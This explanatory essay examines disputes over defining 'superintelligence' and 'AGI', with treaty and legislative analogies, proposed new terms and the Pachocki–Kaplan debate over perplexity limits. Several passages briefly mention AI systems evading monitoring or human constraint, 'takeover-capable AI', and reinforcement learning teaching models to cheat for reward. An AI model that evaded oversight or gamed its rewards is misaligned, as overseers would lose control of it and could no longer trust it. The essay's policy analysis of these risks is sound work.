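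Clearer language would not end the whole dispute. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every plan he knows for building superintelligence ends in a handover or in something at least as bad, and that the only real alternative is not to build it. If he is right, a company contradicts itself if it builds superintelligence while promising that people will stay in charge. Ball is more hopeful, and in his essay for OpenAI he considers how people could keep control of their institutions. The two disagree about what is possible, so they would still disagree if both used Williams's definition.

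The quarrel doesn't appear to have changed any company's products or any government's policy so far. It probably had more effect on reputations, at a sensitive time for Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public the week before. The meaning of "handing over" would matter much more if a legislature tried to ban it, because the health service would need to know whether its liver programme was legal.

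### Must definitions come first?

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that policy intended to govern AI "will systematically (and necessarily) fail" if the word "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies. They point out that people use it for computing methods, products, industries and machines that don't exist.

They are right to warn against careless generalisation, because a sensible rule for chatbots may make no sense for spam filters. But "necessarily" is too strong. "Food" covers oysters, salt and chewing gum, which have little in common apart from how people use them, yet inspectors can still close dirty restaurants. Two international examples are closer to the problem of governing AI.

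More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which doesn't define where space begins. A UN committee has discussed the question since the 1960s without agreeing on an answer. Many people use 100 kilometres above sea level, while American agencies have awarded astronaut wings for flights above 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres. But when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, nobody needed to know the exact boundary, because the satellite had clearly been in space and its debris had landed in Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

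The lack of a legal boundary between airspace and outer space has done little harm because very little operates near where it would be. Few aircraft fly above 25 kilometres, and satellites can't stay up for long below about 150. Companies that sell short trips to the edge of space are starting to fly between those altitudes, and they have more reason to care where the legal boundary lies.

An undefined term can give countries an argument without being the cause of their dispute. In 1976, a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. They argued that the Outer Space Treaty could not stop them because nobody had validly defined outer space. Other countries rejected the claim. Defining space as starting at 100 kilometres would have defeated the argument,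 but the group made the claim because rich countries were taking the best positions, and a definition would not have changed that. Governments addressed that problem more directly in 1988 by agreeing on a plan that reserved at least one position for every country.

There is no such empty gap around the boundary of AGI, since people already disagree about whether the leading models qualify. Superintelligence is still some distance away, so a treaty could use the word for now without causing many arguments over existing systems. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence think that crossing this boundary could do damage, unlike a satellite crossing into space. They want to stop companies before they reach it, so they need to know roughly where it is.

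Terrorism is a harder case, because governments have argued about the definition for decades. India proposed a comprehensive UN convention in 1996, and member states have still not agreed on one. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation have wanted an exemption for armed struggle against foreign occupation, and Western governments have refused to accept that exemption. Both sides understand the proposed wordings, but they disagree because each wording would criminalize people whom some governments support.

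Governments disagree about how to define terrorism, but they have cooperated against it by agreeing on narrower rules. A 1970 convention, which more than 180 countries have joined, requires its members to prosecute or extradite anyone who seizes an aircraft in flight. Later treaties cover taking hostages, planting bombs and paying for attacks. A court can decide whether someone hijacked an aircraft without judging the hijacker's cause. The UN Security Council also keeps lists of people and groups whose assets every country must freeze, and a bank doesn't need a definition of terrorism to check a customer against a list.

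The lack of a definition of terrorism has still done harm. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes but did not define them. Some governments used this freedom to prosecute journalists and political opponents. A law against superintelligence could be abused in a similar way if it let officials decide which companies' models counted as superintelligent.

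### Canada's bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act seems to have failed because it didn't define a key term. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Neither the companies that might have to comply nor the members of Parliament voting on the bill could tell which systems it would cover.

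The government accepted much of this criticism. In late 2023 it proposed a list of seven kinds of high-impact system, including those that make decisions about hiring, health care and policing. The list was far from perfect, but a company that sold software for sorting job applications could now see that the bill would cover its product. The bill still didn't pass over the next year, so the missing definition cannot be the only reason it stalled.

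Critics also objected that the government had consulted too few people, that the act did not cover most of the government's own use of AI, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would police it. The same bill contained a long and disputed reform of privacy law, which the parliamentary committee took up first. The committee had not reached the AI provisions when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill.

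Clear wording would not have saved the AI bill at that point. A cybersecurity bill that both chambers had approved died on the same day, because it had gone back to the House of Commons for a small correction. The missing definition probably delayed the AI bill by some months and reduced goodwill toward it, and the bill might otherwise have passed earlier. But after the election, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada should move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". That disagreement is about whether to regulate, so a better definition of "high-impact" would not have changed his mind.

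### Unclear words and conflicting interests

One way to find out whether a dispute is about words is to ask both sides to describe what they want without the disputed term. Altman and Amodei could each say that elected governments should keep making the laws, and much of their quarrel would disappear. But governments that tried this with "terrorism" would still disagree about armed resistance to occupation, and Microsoft would still have wanted OpenAI's technology even if the term "AGI" had never existed.

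Many decisions about AI don't depend on the disputed terms. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 never mentions AGI, and CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomes the omission, calling the term arbitrary. At a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, and participants thought that definitions based on benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. Several nevertheless pointed out that experts were forecasting earlier arrival dates, which strengthened the case for planning early. Executive Order 14434 could rename AI without changing what any of it does, and a government can likewise hire specialists and protect its power stations without deciding whether a model is AGI.

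A definition matters when something has to start or stop once a system meets it. OpenAI's contract worked this way, and the prison sentences in S. 5493 would too. A definition would also matter to a President deciding whether to skip the usual procedures because a company had announced AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose observable events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Officials could still argue about how to count the research, but it is something a company can record. A trigger that only makes officials reconsider a plan can also be much less precise than one that sends someone to prison.

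Unclear words can also prevent an agreement between governments that both want one. Suppose the United States and China would each rather stop short of superintelligence than race towards it. Each might still refuse to sign a ban if it expected the other to interpret "superintelligence" narrowly and carry on. A clearer definition would help, provided each could check what the other was doing. But if either expected to win the race and dominate the other, it would refuse to sign however clear the definition was.

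Even a clear term may not be enough for governments to reach a comprehensive agreement. In the early 1960s the American, British and Soviet governments knew what a nuclear test was, but they could not agree on inspections to distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations more easily, and left underground testing legal.

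## Would new terms or measurements do better?

People who are unhappy with the word "superintelligence" suggest giving up some of its breadth to make claims easier to check. They would split it into several terms, replace it with predictions or a number, or judge claims by an agreed procedure. Governments made a similar compromise in 1963, when those that wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests settled for a narrower one that they could check.

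### Why words are hard to change

Conceptual engineering is philosophers' term for deliberately assessing concepts and improving or abandoning them. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap described an early version called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them, and could then make many more true generalisations about fish. Carnap wanted a replacement to be exact, useful for making generalisations, fairly simple, and similar enough to the old concept that people were still discussing roughly the same thing. Aguilera Briones considers "AGI" defective in Carnap's sense, because people find it intuitive and can't do without it, but can't use it to settle a claim.

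Speakers can seldom make such a replacement. The philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that a word's meaning depends on things no individual controls, including how millions of people have used it and which experts they rely on. The name "Madagascar", for example, seems to have once referred to part of the African mainland. Europeans applied it to the island by mistake, and it came to mean the island without anyone deciding to change its meaning. Cappelen thinks people should try to improve their concepts anyway, but shouldn't expect to succeed often.

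When astronomers voted in 2006 to redefine "planet" and exclude Pluto, they had more control over their terms than most fields have. Textbooks changed within a few years because their publishers already accepted the International Astronomical Union's authority over such names. Many people still call Pluto a planet, which does no harm. AI has no equivalent of the union, and confusion about superintelligence could do more harm.

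Changing a word also causes problems. People have to learn the new meaning, old documents become misleading, and for years listeners can't tell which meaning a speaker has in mind. The change is still worthwhile if the old word causes serious mistakes and somebody can establish the new meaning. Legislatures and the parties to a contract can do that within their own documents, because a court will apply the definition they wrote, whatever the word means elsewhere. Someone who proposes a better term in a blog post has to rely on other people choosing to use it.

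### Split the word

Some people who worry about AI risk have long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity. Others now apply the word to systems that are somewhat better than people at some tasks. In online debates, some of the first group have proposed calling the machine they fear "overwhelming superintelligence" instead.

Supporters of splitting "superintelligence" into separate terms argue that researchers need to discuss several kinds of system. Close monitoring might be enough to control a moderately superhuman AI but would be useless against a far stronger one. If both systems have the same name, one researcher can say that control would work and another that it would fail, and both can be right. Supporters also suggest choosing a phrase so clumsy that nobody will want to borrow it, since companies and politicians have found "superintelligence"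 attractive for their own purposes.

Other participants asked why people were giving up "superintelligence" so quickly. One thought the word had the right connotation, since Superman is not just slightly stronger than the strongest human, but agreed that a separate term was needed because marketers were taking over the old one. Another preferred words with specific meanings to repeatedly adding stronger intensifiers. One objection to the new phrase is that whether a system is "overwhelming" depends on what it faces as well as on the system itself. The same system might overwhelm a country with poor computer security and fail against one with good security. Another suggestion, "takeover-capable AI", makes this dependence clearer and doesn't imply that a system has to be a genius to be dangerous.

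Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has divided the range between today's systems and superintelligence most finely. Its "automated coder" could replace a company's entire programming staff. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, followed by an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is twice as far ahead of the best humans as those humans are ahead of the median professional.

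This definition gives a figure for Bostrom's "greatly" and is easy to apply in chess. Suppose the median professional player has a rating of 2,500 and the best has 2,850, a gap of 350 points. A superintelligent player would then need a rating twice that gap above the best, or 3,550, which the best chess programs have probably passed. But nobody has a comparable rating scale for managing a committee or teaching literature, so the definition is exact only where a good measurement already exists.

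The futurist David Wood would split the subject by effects instead of ability. Wood (2023), in *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI*, proposes sidelining both AGI and superintelligence in favour of three terms:

- Science, Engineering, and Medicine Transforming AI (SEMTAI) could produce results such as cheap, reliable treatments for cancer and dementia, or abundant green energy.
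- Potentially Catastrophic AI (PCAI) could play a central role in the rapid deaths of 100 million people or more, whether through malice, a mistake or social upheaval.
- Potentially Humanity-Usurping AI (PHUAI), a special case of PCAI, could evade human attempts to constrain it and take charge of the planet's future.

With these terms, people can ask how to get cures while avoiding a catastrophe, without having to settle whether a machine truly understands anything. That would suit the many Americans who want the scientific benefits of superhuman AI but still favor preventing or delaying it.

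However, the terms are better at distinguishing what people hope for from what they fear than at telling AI systems apart. A superhuman medical researcher would be SEMTAI, but if it could also design a deadly virus, it would be PCAI as well. Even a mediocre program might count as PCAI if a government connected it to nuclear missiles. PHUAI closely resembles the part of the Sanders-Casar bill about systems that could disempower humanity, and it would be just as hard for an inspector to test for safely. The names are also unhelpful. Wood suggests pronouncing them "sem tie", "pea sigh" and "foo eye", and someone hearing them for the first time could not guess what they meant.

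### Drop the word and state predictions

People in AI circles often ask whether someone "believes in superintelligence". Critics of the phrase object that it combines several factual questions and turns the answer into a sign of group membership. They would ban the word from the conversation and ask for specific predictions that could turn out false.

Suppose two people each see a 10 per cent chance that AI will take over AI research by 2030 and then improve so fast that humans lose control. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will take over the research, but only a 12.5 per cent chance that loss of control would follow. Ben thinks the chances are 20 per cent and 50 per cent. They would probably give similar answers if asked whether they believe in superintelligence. But if a company fully automated its research next year, Ana's estimate of the chance of losing control would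 rise to only 12.5 per cent, while Ben's would rise to 50 per cent. Stating the two predictions separately shows this difference.

Defenders of the phrase think it marks a real difference of opinion. One of them explained that a superintelligence here means a system that could do any work a person can do at a computer, at least as well. Most experts would call that AGI, so the explanation blurs the two terms.

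In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related argument against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also argue that it encourages bad science, because researchers can't show that they have failed to reach a goal nobody has specified, and that it lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. They want researchers to choose more specific goals, pursue several at once, and involve more people in the choice. For instance, a hospital network could ask for a program that finds early pancreatic cancer on scans as reliably as a specialist. Doctors could test whether the program worked, and patients could say whether they would rather have something else.

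Cappelen has argued for abandoning the word "democracy", which is far more popular than "superintelligence". He thinks people would lose little by discussing elections, courts and voting rights directly. Whether the same is true of "superintelligence" depends on what people need to say. Forecasters would lose almost nothing by giving it up, but campaigners would lose a word they can use in slogans and would probably lose most of their audience.

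A more serious weakness is that a list of predictions covers only what people have thought of. People who fear superintelligence often worry about breadth itself, because a system with enough general ability might do something nobody listed. Several companies are also openly trying to build general systems, and their critics need a way to refer to those systems. They could write "AI that outperforms people at nearly everything", but most of them would want a shorter term for repeated use.

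### Agree on a procedure

People who won't give up their own definitions could still agree on how to judge them. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for deciding whether a definition of AGI is good enough to serve as a public standard. He built it using a method from design science, a field that studies how to build useful tools for messy problems. The procedure could also work for superintelligence.

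The judge first collects definitions that have a named author and a stated measure, then groups them by what they count as an achievement, such as completing tasks, replacing workers or learning new skills quickly. Next, the judge marks each definition low, partial or high on five questions and gives a written reason for every mark. The table gives Aguilera Briones's marks for OpenAI's charter definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the last column, the same questions are applied to the main clause of the Sanders-Casar bill, which covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks.

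| Question | OpenAI's charter | Main clause of the Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent judges agree on whether a system passes? | partial | low, since the clause sets no test |
| Does the definition require breadth that nobody can redefine after seeing the results? | partial | partial at best, since "most" has no list behind it |
| Does it say whether the system must act on its own? | partial | low, since the clause doesn't mention it |
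| Does it say whom or what to compare the system with? | partial | low, since "human" could mean a median worker or the best expert |
| Will the same rule mean the same thing in ten years? | partial | low, since human performance will change as people get better tools |

The marks don't add up to a total. Aguilera Briones thinks a single score would hide the disagreements the procedure is supposed to reveal, such as when a definition is easy to test but requires hardly any breadth.

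Finally, the judge asks who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can challenge it and who can change the rule. These questions would have been useful to Microsoft in 2019, when it let its commercial rights depend on a definition that OpenAI had written. The companies later added an expert panel, which fixed the certification problem, but they could still change the rule.

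The audit may matter most to countries without a leading AI company. If such a country writes "AGI" into a law and relies on an American company's definition, the company can influence when the law takes effect. Aguilera Briones wants countries to be able to contest and revise definitions they import, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty". He adds that a national ministry's definition deserves the same scrutiny, because the ministry may have interests too.

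A definition can get high marks without being about the right thing. "AI that runs on more than 100,000 chips" would do well on the question about agreement between judges, but it doesn't specify what the system can do. The marks also depend on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones chose his questions for settling public disputes, and he accepts that a definition meant to trigger early precautions should tolerate some false alarms, as a smoke detector does. No one has yet tested whether independent judges would give the same marks. A company could also ignore an outcome it disliked unless a law or contract required it to comply.

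### Replace the word with a number

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track a quantity called perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. It measures how well a language model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. For a text of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ (where *n* = *N*), the formula is

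perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) ]

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplied together these make 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 1.

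Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this figure, called the loss, which falls from 1.04 to 0.69 in the example. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

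Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and some predictions require a lot of intelligence. For example, understanding a correct proof helps in predicting its next line. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the ability of modern AI comes from training in prediction, and that other methods mainly harness that ability. Perplexity also has an advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws. More efficient training can let a model fall below such a threshold, but its perplexity still shows how well it predicts.

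Pachocki wants companies to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the idea by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but moving past each threshold would require proof of adequate safeguards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that they would want limits even for an AI that shared human values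 perfectly, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Tony Rost similarly worries about rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But an IQ score compares a person with other people, while perplexity has no useful human reference point here. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, and people are worse at this on ordinary web text than even small language models from around 2020, which could barely write a coherent page. Perplexity can therefore show which of two models predicts better, but not how much smarter than people either one is, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

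Constantin also notes that their post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems premature for a proposal presented as a starting point, but it won't restrict anyone until it gives a figure for the limit.

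### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards other kinds of training.

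Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Loss measures only pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

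| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its capabilities but no maximum. A regulator would need a maximum to keep systems below a dangerous level.

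OpenAI's published curve supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Scores on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a limit on loss would have missed most of what changed in those years. But the curve has been falling again since GPT-5.3, and the measure could still detect the next advance even though it missed the progress of 2024.

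Comparing companies is harder still. Kaplan says each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights. One reason, according to Davidmanheim, is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the page into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks much closer to any limit, although it predicts no better. Companies could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test text. If the text were public, models could learn it in training, and if each company used its own private text, outsiders could not check the result.

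Kaplan's most important objection may be the one about incentives. A company that had reached the limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat when cheating earns the reward. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best ones overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take nearly two. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to them exactly, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into whatever it still allowed. Even so, the extra time could be valuable to people trying to develop safeguards.

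Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to share data on loss and add three measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The measures of evasion and research speed relate more closely to what people fear about superintelligence than any score of how well a model predicts text.

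Measurements are also harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation group METR, warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A capability score depends on which tests go into it, and the score Kaplan uses against OpenAI's measure is Anthropic's own. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three things, each of which requires someone to decide what to count: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power.

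Faisal also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is the threshold for a "frontier model" in California's SB 53, so the law's definition may already exclude some models at the frontier.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Expressibility | Shared reference | Applicability | Comprehension |
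|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the word | better, since more distinctions have names | better among specialists who adopt the terms | little change without a measurement for each term | poor for acronyms, better for "takeover-capable AI" |
| State predictions | little change, at greater length | good if the predictions are specific | good for scoring forecasts, weaker for a ban, which may miss unforeseen dangers | good, though people lose a convenient word |
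| Agree on a procedure | no change | reveals disagreements but does not end them | helps officials choose a definition they can apply | little change |
| Use perplexity | no change | good within one company, poor between companies | good once companies agree on a text and a checker | very poor |

Each remedy suits different users. Forecasters can stop using the word now, without anyone else's agreement, and researchers can split it into several terms for use among themselves. A legislature can use Aguilera Briones's questions before it votes, while the definition is still easy to change. Inspectors could check perplexity or, preferably, a set of measures like Kaplan's.

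Inspectors and the public would still need some way to connect the number to what they care about. A toxicologist can tell people what a given dose of a poison does, so they understand why there is a limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A legislature that set the limit at 0.70 couldn't tell voters what harm it was meant to prevent.
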